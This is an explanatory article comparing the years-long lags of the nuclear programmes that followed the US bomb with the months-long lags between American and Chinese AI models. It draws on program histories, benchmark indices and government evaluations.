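# Why AI techniques reach rivals in months when nuclear weapons took years

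## What a lag consists of, and what bombs and AI models are made from

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. The Soviet Union exploded its own four years and six weeks later, on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The dates come from OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history page, and Burr's (2009) edited collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test.

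The lag can be much shorter in artificial intelligence. On 12 September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model it said was trained to spend more time on a problem before responding (OpenAI, 2024). On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and claimed that it performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025).

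Here, a lag is the time between a leader's first success and a rival's equivalent success. Some nuclear lags lasted decades, while AI lags of months are common. Secrecy may explain the difference. States classify nuclear knowledge, which means they legally control who may know or publish it, while much AI research has been published openly. If secrecy is the reason, AI developers could lengthen their lead by keeping more of their work secret, but otherwise they might accept the drawbacks of secrecy and gain little. To judge whether it is, we need to know what a rival must obtain to build a bomb and to build an AI model.

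### What a fission bomb needs

A fission bomb draws its energy from a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Only fissile material can sustain this reaction, which for weapons means enriched uranium or plutonium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* describes getting enough of this material as the most significant technical hurdle to building a weapon, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes the lack of it as the main constraint.

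There are two ways to make the fissile material for a bomb, and one is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Just 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. This is hard because the isotopes have almost identical chemical and physical properties. The usual method today is to turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which gradually separate the slightly heavier atoms from the lighter ones. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons programmes usually aim for 90 percent or more.

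The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms when neutrons irradiate uranium, and a reprocessing plant can then extract it from the spent fuel. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so the plant can separate them chemically, and in that respect the job is easier than enrichment. But the spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so the plant needs heavy shielding and remotely operated equipment.

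Whether a state uses uranium or plutonium, it must build specialised facilities and learn to run them before it has material for a bomb. According to the Council on Foreign Relations explainer *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?*, a state that can already enrich uranium can produce enough for one weapon within months. Acquiring that ability takes most of the time.

A state also needs a design. Part of the knowledge behind the first designs was never secret. When President Truman announced the Soviet explosion, he recalled saying nearly four years earlier that the essential theory was "already widely known" and that foreign research could catch up in time (Truman Library, 1949). To turn theory into a working weapon, engineers also need measurements, procedures and some tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and that documents do not fully convey.

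Testing can also add to the lag. In July 1945 the United States had two bomb designs. Its scientists trusted the uranium design and had enough enriched uranium for only one bomb, so most of that bomb left for the Pacific without a full test, two days before the plutonium design was tested at Trinity. The plutonium design was novel, and the scientists thought a test was vital, both to confirm the design and to gather data. They had good reason to test it, because the explosion released the energy of about 21,000 tons of TNT, four times what most of the staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb, had predicted.

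### What a frontier AI model needs

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models that exist at a given date. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), names compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs. Compute means the chips that developers use to train and run models, and the calculations done on them. Engineers should also count as an input, since the report points out that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and talent to carry it out.

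The word "algorithms" covers a wide range of training techniques, meaning any methods or know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. RAND's term for this is "algorithmic insight." Techniques range from ideas that can be explained in a few sentences of conversation to tens of thousands of lines of code.

Training has two main stages, and DeepSeek published enough about R1 to show both. In pretraining, a model processes text and adjusts its weights to get better at predicting what comes next. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the model R1 was built on has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages and e-books. After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal about language, mathematics and code but has had no practice as an assistant.

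The later stage usually begins with examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning follows: the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For R1, DeepSeek had the model write 16 attempts at each question. On mathematics problems, a simple program compared the final answer with the known one; on programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. If attempt *i* earned the score *r*ᵢ, its weight in training, the "advantage", was

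*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

so that an attempt counted in its own favour only by as much as it beat the other fifteen. No human had to write out the reasoning. In an experimental version that skipped the imitation step, the share of problems solved on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent in the course of this training. R1 itself went through further rounds, partly to make its reasoning readable, and reached 79.8 percent.

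The idea can be explained in a paragraph, but carrying it out took a pretrained model of 671 billion weights and the machinery to generate and score hundreds of long attempts for each training step. A rival who learns the idea still has to obtain a model and machinery to use it.

Most users of a leading commercial model never receive its weights. The company keeps them on machines it controls, and customers send text and get text back through a website or an API, which lets other programs do the same. OpenAI launched o1-preview this way, with a cap of 30 messages a week for ChatGPT subscribers, and the *o1-preview* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists its weights as closed. DeepSeek instead released R1 as an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights, and its licence lets people adapt the model and sell the result.

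Even when an AI model is closed, its paying customers can collect its answers and use them to train another model, whereas nuclear weapons have no comparable customers. This kind of training is called distillation, and the model that supplies the answers is usually the stronger one. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into six smaller models, which it released.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stealing a model's weights from stealing a technique. A thief with the weights can run that model at once, with no research of their own. Stealing a technique doesn't give the thief a model, but they can use it in every later model they have the means to train.

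### Capability lag, technique lag and the undisclosed period

The same distinction divides the AI lag into two lags, which can differ in length. The capability lag is the time until a rival's model scores as well as the leader's, by whatever method. The technique lag is the time until a rival can use the same method, whether or not its model is as strong. A developer who distils a competitor's model may catch up on scores while knowing little about how the original was made, which makes the capability lag shorter. The technique lag is shorter for a university group that understands a method perfectly but lacks the chips to train a competitive model.

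The date when one AI model matches another is harder to fix than the date of the first Soviet nuclear explosion, because it depends on which test is used. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 44.6 percent for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1-preview 73.3 percent. By these figures, which each company published about its own model, DeepSeek had overtaken o1-preview in competition mathematics by January 2025 but was still slightly behind in science.

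The technique lag is even less clear. OpenAI disclosed that it used reinforcement learning to train o1, but not the details of its algorithm. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for what it called "competitive advantage". Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that DeepSeek used the same method.

Before any public comparison is possible, there is an undisclosed period, when a developer has a capability but outsiders don't know that it exists. For the general public, this period lasted three weeks in the American case, from Trinity to the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and 25 days in the Soviet case. The Soviet leadership had wanted secrecy so that the United States would not speed up its own weapons work. But on 3 September 1949 an American aircraft on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters, and on 23 September Truman announced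 the Soviet test. Burr notes that a CIA paper from three days earlier still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

This matters for the opening comparison, which uses the dates of explosions for nuclear weapons but release dates for AI models. Each company had its model for some time before releasing it. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had the capability for six months before anyone outside knew and DeepSeek had it for one, the lag between their first successes would be about nine months, rather than the four months between their releases. A company can also disclose a capability before giving access to it. In September 2024, OpenAI published scores for the full o1 while offering customers only the preview.

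### A simple formula for the lag

The following formula is this reference's own simplification and does not come from the literature:

**lag = S + max(L, M) + B**

Here S is the delay between the leader's success and the rival's start, L is the time the rival needs to learn how, M is the time it needs to get the materials (fissile material for a bomb, compute and data for a model), and B is the time it needs to build and test. The formula uses max(L, M), the longer of L and M, on the assumption that the rival works on both at once and needs both before it can build. S is negative if the rival started before the leader succeeded.

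The binding constraint is the slowest requirement, the one whose removal would shorten the lag. Here it is the longer of L and M. Secrecy about a method lengthens only L, so its effect on the lag depends on how L compares with M, as some invented round numbers show.

| Invented case | S | L | M | B | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow materials, little secrecy | 0 | 2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years |
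| Slow materials, strict secrecy | 0 | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years |
| Slow materials, extreme secrecy | 0 | 7 years | 5 years | 1 year | 8 years |
| Quick materials, little secrecy | 1 month | 2 months | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| Quick materials, strict secrecy | 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 9 months |

In the first two rows, secrecy doubles the time to learn, but the lag stays the same because the rival spends those years waiting for material anyway. Secrecy lengthens the lag only when learning takes more than five years, and then only by the excess. In the last two rows, learning is the bottleneck, so four more months of learning add four months to the lag. The rows are not labelled "bomb" and "AI" because the formula does not determine which rows apply to which technology. An AI developer who must wait two years for chips is limited by material, as in the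 first row.

Hiding a capability's existence, rather than only its method, can also lengthen S if the rival would start only after hearing of it. Secrecy can lengthen L only until the rival finds the method independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as part of a technique's "shelf life", which they put at weeks for some techniques and possibly years for others.

The formula is crude, partly because its steps overlap. In July 1945, the United States was already preparing several more plutonium bombs before the Trinity test showed that the design worked. DeepSeek released the model underlying R1 in December 2024, a month before R1 itself, so it already had much of what R1 needed.

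The more serious fault is that L and M are not independent, since knowledge also speeds up the making of materials. Enrichment is a technology that people can learn, sell or steal, and the Union of Concerned Scientists cites its illicit transfer from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran. If stolen plans for an enrichment plant cut M in the first row from five years to four, the lag falls to five years. Keeping those plans secret would have kept the lag a year longer, even though material was the binding constraint throughout. Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviet programme "a year or two". Spying could have sped up plutonium production, bomb design or both, and the total alone does not show which.

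In AI the dependence is stronger, because a better technique directly reduces the compute a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that average rate, a rival eight months behind on techniques needs twice the compute to get the same result, so keeping a technique secret makes the rival wait longer for chips.

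## How long the lags have been

Six states tested a fission bomb between 1945 and 1974. India, the last of them, did so almost 29 years after the United States, but for much of that time its government was not trying to build one, so the gap overstates how hard the bomb was to copy. The table therefore gives two figures for each state: the years between the first American test and its own, and the years between its decision to build a bomb and its first test.

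| State | First fission test | Decision | Years after first US test | Years from decision to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | October 1941: Roosevelt approves a bomb programme | 0 | 3.8 |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | August 1945: Stalin orders a crash programme | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 3 October 1952 | January 1947: a secret cabinet committee decides | 7.2 | 5.7 |
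| France | 13 February 1960 | December 1954: Mendès France's government backs secret weapons work | 14.6 | 5.1 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | January 1955: Mao and other party leaders decide | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| India | 18 May 1974 | September 1972: Indira Gandhi authorises a device | 28.8 | 1.7 |

Counting from the decision is often fairer, since some states started late because they did not yet want a bomb. French governments hesitated for nine years after the war. Nehru, India's prime minister until 1964, publicly opposed nuclear weapons. The People's Republic of China did not exist until 1949. Counting from the decision removes S, the delay before the rival starts, from the formula for the lag and leaves the part that secrecy about methods can lengthen.

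The decision dates are debatable because governments usually commit in stages. Stalin restarted a small uranium project in September 1942, and counting from then gives the Soviet Union almost seven years instead of four. India's 1.7 years is the least reliable number in the table. Prime Minister Shastri approved preparatory work on a nuclear explosion in November 1964, nine and a half years before the test. By 1972 India had a reactor and a plant that had separated plutonium, so the government could decide late and still test soon afterward.

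Except for India, the followers took four to ten years from decision to test. All of them took longer than the United States, which had nobody to copy. They knew a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union had American design information from its spies. So something besides ignorance of how a bomb works must have slowed them down.

Test dates also miss some bombs. South Africa built six without announcing a test and dismantled them before admitting in 1993 that they had existed. Israel has never confirmed that it has any. The table also covers only fission bombs, and China overtook France in developing the hydrogen bomb.

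### The AI record

The decision column has no equivalent for AI. The leading Chinese and American companies were already building the same kind of model for most of the period measured, so the wait before a rival starts is usually short.

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Through late 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

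Epoch measures capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score for each model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that the index relies on item response theory, a method that also serves to compare people who took different exams. In its usual form, an AI model with capability *C* should get

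expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 percent. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once, so a model need not have taken every test. On the resulting scale GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

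In October 2025, Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and about 7 points. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months and 8 points. The strongest open-weight models of early 2026 were mostly Chinese, so four months is also a rough estimate of the recent gap between the United States and China.

Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A rival that is 8 points behind may therefore be well over four months behind.

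The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models in July 2026, covering cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

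AISI got the lower figure from 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on one of them takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the second comparison because it has fewer networks than tasks.

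The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI, like AISI, found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. An earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, about eight months behind.

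Other estimates fall in the same range. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research found that open models were about 5.7 months behind in a study of 291 cyber tasks. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. These are averages or results for particular models, and individual lags vary a lot. But even Epoch's longest gap, 14 months, is only a little over a quarter of the shortest nuclear lag when both are measured from the leader's success.

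### How to compute a gap

To compute an AI lag, choose a score, find the date on which the leader first reached it and the date on which the rival did, and subtract:

lag at score *s* = (date the rival reached *s*) − (date the leader reached *s*)

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scores 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published with its open-weight comparison. The earliest American model in that table with at least that score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6.

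This number is imprecise. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that interval, Kimi K2.6 would match GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. At the top, it would have led the table on the day it came out. The true uncertainty is probably smaller than this range suggests, because an error in the scale tends to move all the models' scores together, but it is surely more than a few weeks.

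Companies release models every few weeks or months, so two models rarely have the same score, and analysts must choose what to compare. scaling01 calculated the lag in different ways for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Its estimated score on Epoch's index fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag is 4.4 months when Kimi K3 is compared with the stronger model and 5.3 months when it is compared with the weaker one. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models and measuring the gap between the lines gives 6.1 months. A trend line averages out the effect of irregular release dates, but it also hides a sudden jump, if Kimi K3 was one.

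All three figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Kimi K3 had in July. They don't measure how long China will need to match the best American model. To project that, scaling01 estimated Claude Mythos Preview's score at 161 and extended the Chinese trend to the same level. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the Chinese trend would reach its level in March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly nine to 14. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai each give a lag of a little under nine months.

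These forecasts depend on the trends continuing, but they point to a weakness in the backward-looking averages, which only include lags that have ended. If the leader has recently sped up, the lags still running will turn out longer than the completed ones.

News reports often give the gap in scores rather than in time. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the shortfall of Chinese models shrank from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. A 6 percent gap could be a month of progress or a year, depending on how fast the leader was improving on those tests.

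### What distorts the figures

The choice of test affects the measured lag more than the arithmetic does, as three Chinese models illustrate. The first row uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis that heavily weights coding and agent tasks, in which a model takes actions with software tools. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb looked up the earliest closed model with the same index value for two of the models. scaling01 did the calculation for Kimi K3.

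| Months behind, by test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | 5 | 4 | no figure |
| AISI, whole simulated attack | more than 7 | just under 7 | no figure |
| Epoch's index (scaling01's estimate) | no figure | no figure | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| CAISI, all subjects | about 8 | about 6 | no figure |

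DeepSeek's model was two or eight months behind, depending on who tested it and which tests they used. The Artificial Analysis index gives the shortest lag for each of the three models.

One possible reason is tuning to benchmarks. A developer that knows which tests people will look at can train on similar problems, which raises its score more than its general ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard across many AI companies and says that many buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. American companies do it too, so it shortens the measured lag only if the rival does more of it.

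Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released two months and less than three weeks earlier. By Z.ai's account, the lag was about two months at most. But when CAISI tested the model on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6, which was already more than four months old.

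PortBench is also a hard test, and hard tests tend to show larger gaps even when the questions are public. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, CAISI measured 91.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 90.9 for Opus 4.8. There was no visible gap because the best models were already close to the maximum score. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, against 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Secret questions cannot explain a gap of that size on a public test.

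The reception of Kimi K3 followed the same pattern. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of building web pages. But AISI and CAISI tested it together and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautioned that its cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks, and is less certain than its scores for other models. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 was also still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on a demanding mathematics benchmark.

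Testers can also make a rival look too weak. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not search for the settings that give their best performance. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower, so a tester who had not used it would have measured a longer lag.

Release dates cause a different problem, because they leave out the time between training a model and releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. Outsiders who tried to measure the frontier during those months were measuring older models.

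Some undisclosed periods have been shorter. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 warns that this may not have been the final version.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Epoch's seven-month estimate understates the American lead, because American companies often hold their best models internally for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. The article adds two months to correct for this. Adding time is plausible, but the two months is the writer's personal estimate, and nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to check it.

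### Where the nine months come from

On 27 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might be widening to as much as nine months. The article names no source for the nine. It starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It then cites several reports of new difficulties for Chinese companies:

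- Reuters, on Zhipu allegedly delaying releases because it had less access to advanced chips.
- Bloomberg, on unused computing capacity in Asia after the United States tightened its rules on renting it out.
- The Information, on DeepSeek's trouble with American defences against distillation.

The article concludes from these reports that the gap of three to six months could grow to nine if distillation gets harder. The nine-month figure is a projection, since none of the reports, as Tom's Hardware describes them, measured a lag of that length. The article does not explain why the added difficulty should lengthen the gap by three months instead of one or six.

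The article also cites an Epoch report of a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This report is probably the 16 October finding in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research. That finding covers only cyber capabilities. On Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Tom's Hardware also cites the Artificial Analysis index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. However, Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so some of the apparent widening of the gap came from the new method.

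It is unclear whether the gap is growing. AISI's estimate of four to seven months in July and Epoch's of six to seven in October both concern cyber tasks, but the tests differ, so the higher lower bound is weak evidence of a growing gap. China Daily reported the narrowest gap on record seven weeks before Tom's Hardware warned of a wider one. A nine-month lag would be only slightly longer than the eight months CAISI had found for DeepSeek V4. It is quite possible that the lag is growing, since American companies released much stronger models during 2026. To show this, someone would have to run the same tests on successive Chinese models and find a longer lag each time.

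Similar numbers appear elsewhere with different meanings. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China". ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's average, which brings it to nine. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai also give nearly nine months, but that figure is a forecast of when they will match one particular model. Anyone quoting "nine months" should say which of these they mean.

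### Technique lags

Nearly all of these AI figures are capability lags. Nobody publishes a systematic series of technique lags, because a training technique has no score of its own and companies seldom announce when they first got one to work.

The lag for OpenAI's reasoning models depends heavily on which dates are compared. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. An OpenAI project called Q*, which press reports later linked to o1, existed by November 2023, about 14 months before R1. It is not publicly known when either company first got its method working. The technique lag was more than a year if Q* already used the method behind o1 and DeepSeek got its own version working shortly before releasing R1, but shorter if Q* was only an early experiment or DeepSeek had its method much earlier.

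## Fissile material and test devices

The Soviet Union and Britain spent much of the time they took to build a bomb making fissile material. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme in which the United States built the first bombs with British and Canadian help, gives an idea of the scale of this work. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, a page based on Stephen Schwartz's 1998 book *Atomic Audit*, breaks the total down by site.

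| Site | Purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, other research, heavy water, overhead | $237 million | 13% |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, argues from these figures that the project was more industrial production than scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Nearly three-quarters of the money went on "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other start-up costs, and the rest on running the sites. He argues that Germany came nowhere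 near a bomb because its project never grew from laboratory work into an industry. Its physicists were wrong about some things and behind on others, but not by much.

These shares exaggerate what a follower has to do. The United States ran three enrichment processes at Oak Ridge and made plutonium at Hanford, but one route is enough for a bomb, and Hanford cost a third as much as Oak Ridge. Cost is also a poor measure of time, since a rich state can pay to build an expensive plant quickly. The dates of the Soviet and British programmes are better evidence of how long a follower takes.

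### The Soviet search for uranium

The Soviet Union first had to find uranium. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), says in an interview that when Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, his government did not know where the ore would come from (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Soviet geologists knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not produce very much.

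In 1944 the United States and Britain formed the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium ore around the world and limit other countries' access to it. In late 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported that the countries in the trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium ore, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). But that figure covered only known deposits. Few people had looked for uranium before the war, when it was used mainly as a yellow pigment, and Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out that it turned out to be reasonably plentiful.

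Unlike secrecy, buying up ore can delay a rival who already knows how to build a bomb, just as a shortage of chips can delay an AI developer who already knows a technique. But buying up ore works only until the rival finds another supply.

The Soviet Union found uranium in eastern Europe. In 1945 a Soviet mission to occupied Germany discovered 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Yulii Khariton, who later ran the Soviet bomb laboratory, said that this had saved a year in building the first reactor. By comparison, East German mines produced 17.2 tonnes of uranium in all of 1946, according to Wismut, the company that mined it there.

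Uranium mining then expanded. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about a thousand people in early 1945. By 1951 it employed over 600,000, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it.

### From ore to a Soviet bomb

Soviet engineers had to turn the ore into pure metal, build a small experimental reactor, build a larger one to make plutonium in quantity, and extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books dates the main steps:

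- The experimental reactor started in December 1946, 16 months after Stalin's order.
- The production reactor started in June 1948, 18 months after that.
- The bomb exploded in August 1949, another 14 months later.

In June 1945, before any of this work began, Khariton's team had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from a spy. They could not be sure it was reliable, so they checked everything themselves, but they could do this while others built the reactors.

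The United States, which had no bomb to copy, took 31 and a half months to get from its first reactor, in December 1942, to the Trinity test. The Soviet Union had a copied design but still took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test. The copied design may have made up for other disadvantages, since the war had devastated Soviet industry.

Holloway recalled in his interview that the production reactor's operators had to close it for a year, but according to another page from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it was working satisfactorily by the autumn of 1948. The stoppage was probably shorter than a year, since a closure that long is hard to fit between June 1948 and August 1949. Either way, the programme was well behind schedule, as Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had originally aimed for 1947.

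Enrichment went even worse, and the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway thinks that if it had come earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have used uranium and the simpler design that goes with it. Instead, the Soviet Union copied the American plutonium bomb because plutonium was the material it had.

From 1948, trouble starting up the enrichment plant was a more likely cause of the Soviet delay in producing enriched uranium than a shortage of ore. Holloway (2004) mentions this trouble in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. According to the museum's history of the trust, Soviet mines produced enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment by 1948, but the enriched uranium was still three years away. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on Soviet spying, attributes the lack of enriched uranium to Western control of good ore, which may be true of the first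 years.

In September 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years to develop the scientific knowledge and five years of major effort to solve the industrial problems. If L is three years and M is five, the formula gives a lag of at least five years, but the actual lag was four. Gordin thinks Groves was right that the uranium shortage, the poor state of heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy would slow the Soviet Union down. Groves had not counted on Stalin's ability to force the whole economy to work towards a bomb.

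### Britain knew the design and waited for plutonium

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war and already knew much of the design, yet Britain took almost six years to get from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. This suggests that ignorance of the design was not the main cause of the nuclear lags.

William Penney, a physicist who had been at Los Alamos, led the weapons work but learned of the decision only in May 1947. By 1 July he had finished a report that described the American plutonium bomb, listed the tasks involved in reproducing it and identified the questions that needed more research. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's Nuclear Weapons*, the report was about as detailed as the description the Soviet Union had received from its spy.

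The plutonium took much longer. In December 1945 the government decided to build at least one reactor, a year before it decided to build a bomb. Construction began in September 1947 at Windscale, on the Irish Sea coast. The first production reactor there started in October 1950, and the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel started in February 1952. On 31 March 1952 Windscale produced its first piece of plutonium metal, which was about the size of a ten-pence coin and not pure enough for a bomb. To keep to the schedule, Penney needed enough for a bomb by 1 August. Windscale's output fell slightly short, so some Canadian plutonium also went into the bomb.

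These dates can go into the formula for the lag, S + max(L, M) + B. In the table, M for Britain runs to the 1 August deadline. The Soviet sources do not say when there was enough plutonium for a bomb, so the table shows M and B together.

| | Soviet Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| S: from Trinity to the decision | 1 month | 18 months |
| L: from the decision to a written description of the design | 0 (already in hand) | 6 months |
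| M: from the decision to enough plutonium | 48 months, including B | 67 months |
| B: from enough plutonium to the test | counted in M | 2 months |
| Lag after Trinity | 49 months | 87 months |

Penney's report could have taken five years instead of six months, and the British lag would still come out at 87 months.

Penney's team had a description of a bomb but still needed years to develop it, and some of that work could not begin without plutonium. The metallurgists had chosen an alloy for the bomb's core, but they could not be sure it was practicable until they had plutonium metal to work with, at the end of 1951. No one can tell how soon the designers could have finished if the plutonium had come earlier, because in 1950 officials fixed the test for October 1952, and everyone then worked to that date.

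India took 20 months to go from decision to test, which gives a rough idea of how long the remaining work takes when a state already has the plutonium. A state without India's earlier preparatory work would need longer.

### Other explanations for the British delay

The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), an article by government historians, notes that ministers made the decision knowing Britain could not afford it, and that the ministers in charge of spending were absent. More money might have let the work start faster, but money was not what the engineers lacked most in the summer of 1949, when the plutonium programme was in its worst trouble.

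Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of the plutonium plants, feared he would miss his March 1952 deadline. Lord Portal, who oversaw the whole programme, assured him that "even a million" on wide safety margins would be well spent. Gowing (1974) comments that the reply only showed Hinton how little Portal understood his problems (*Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, excerpts from her official history).

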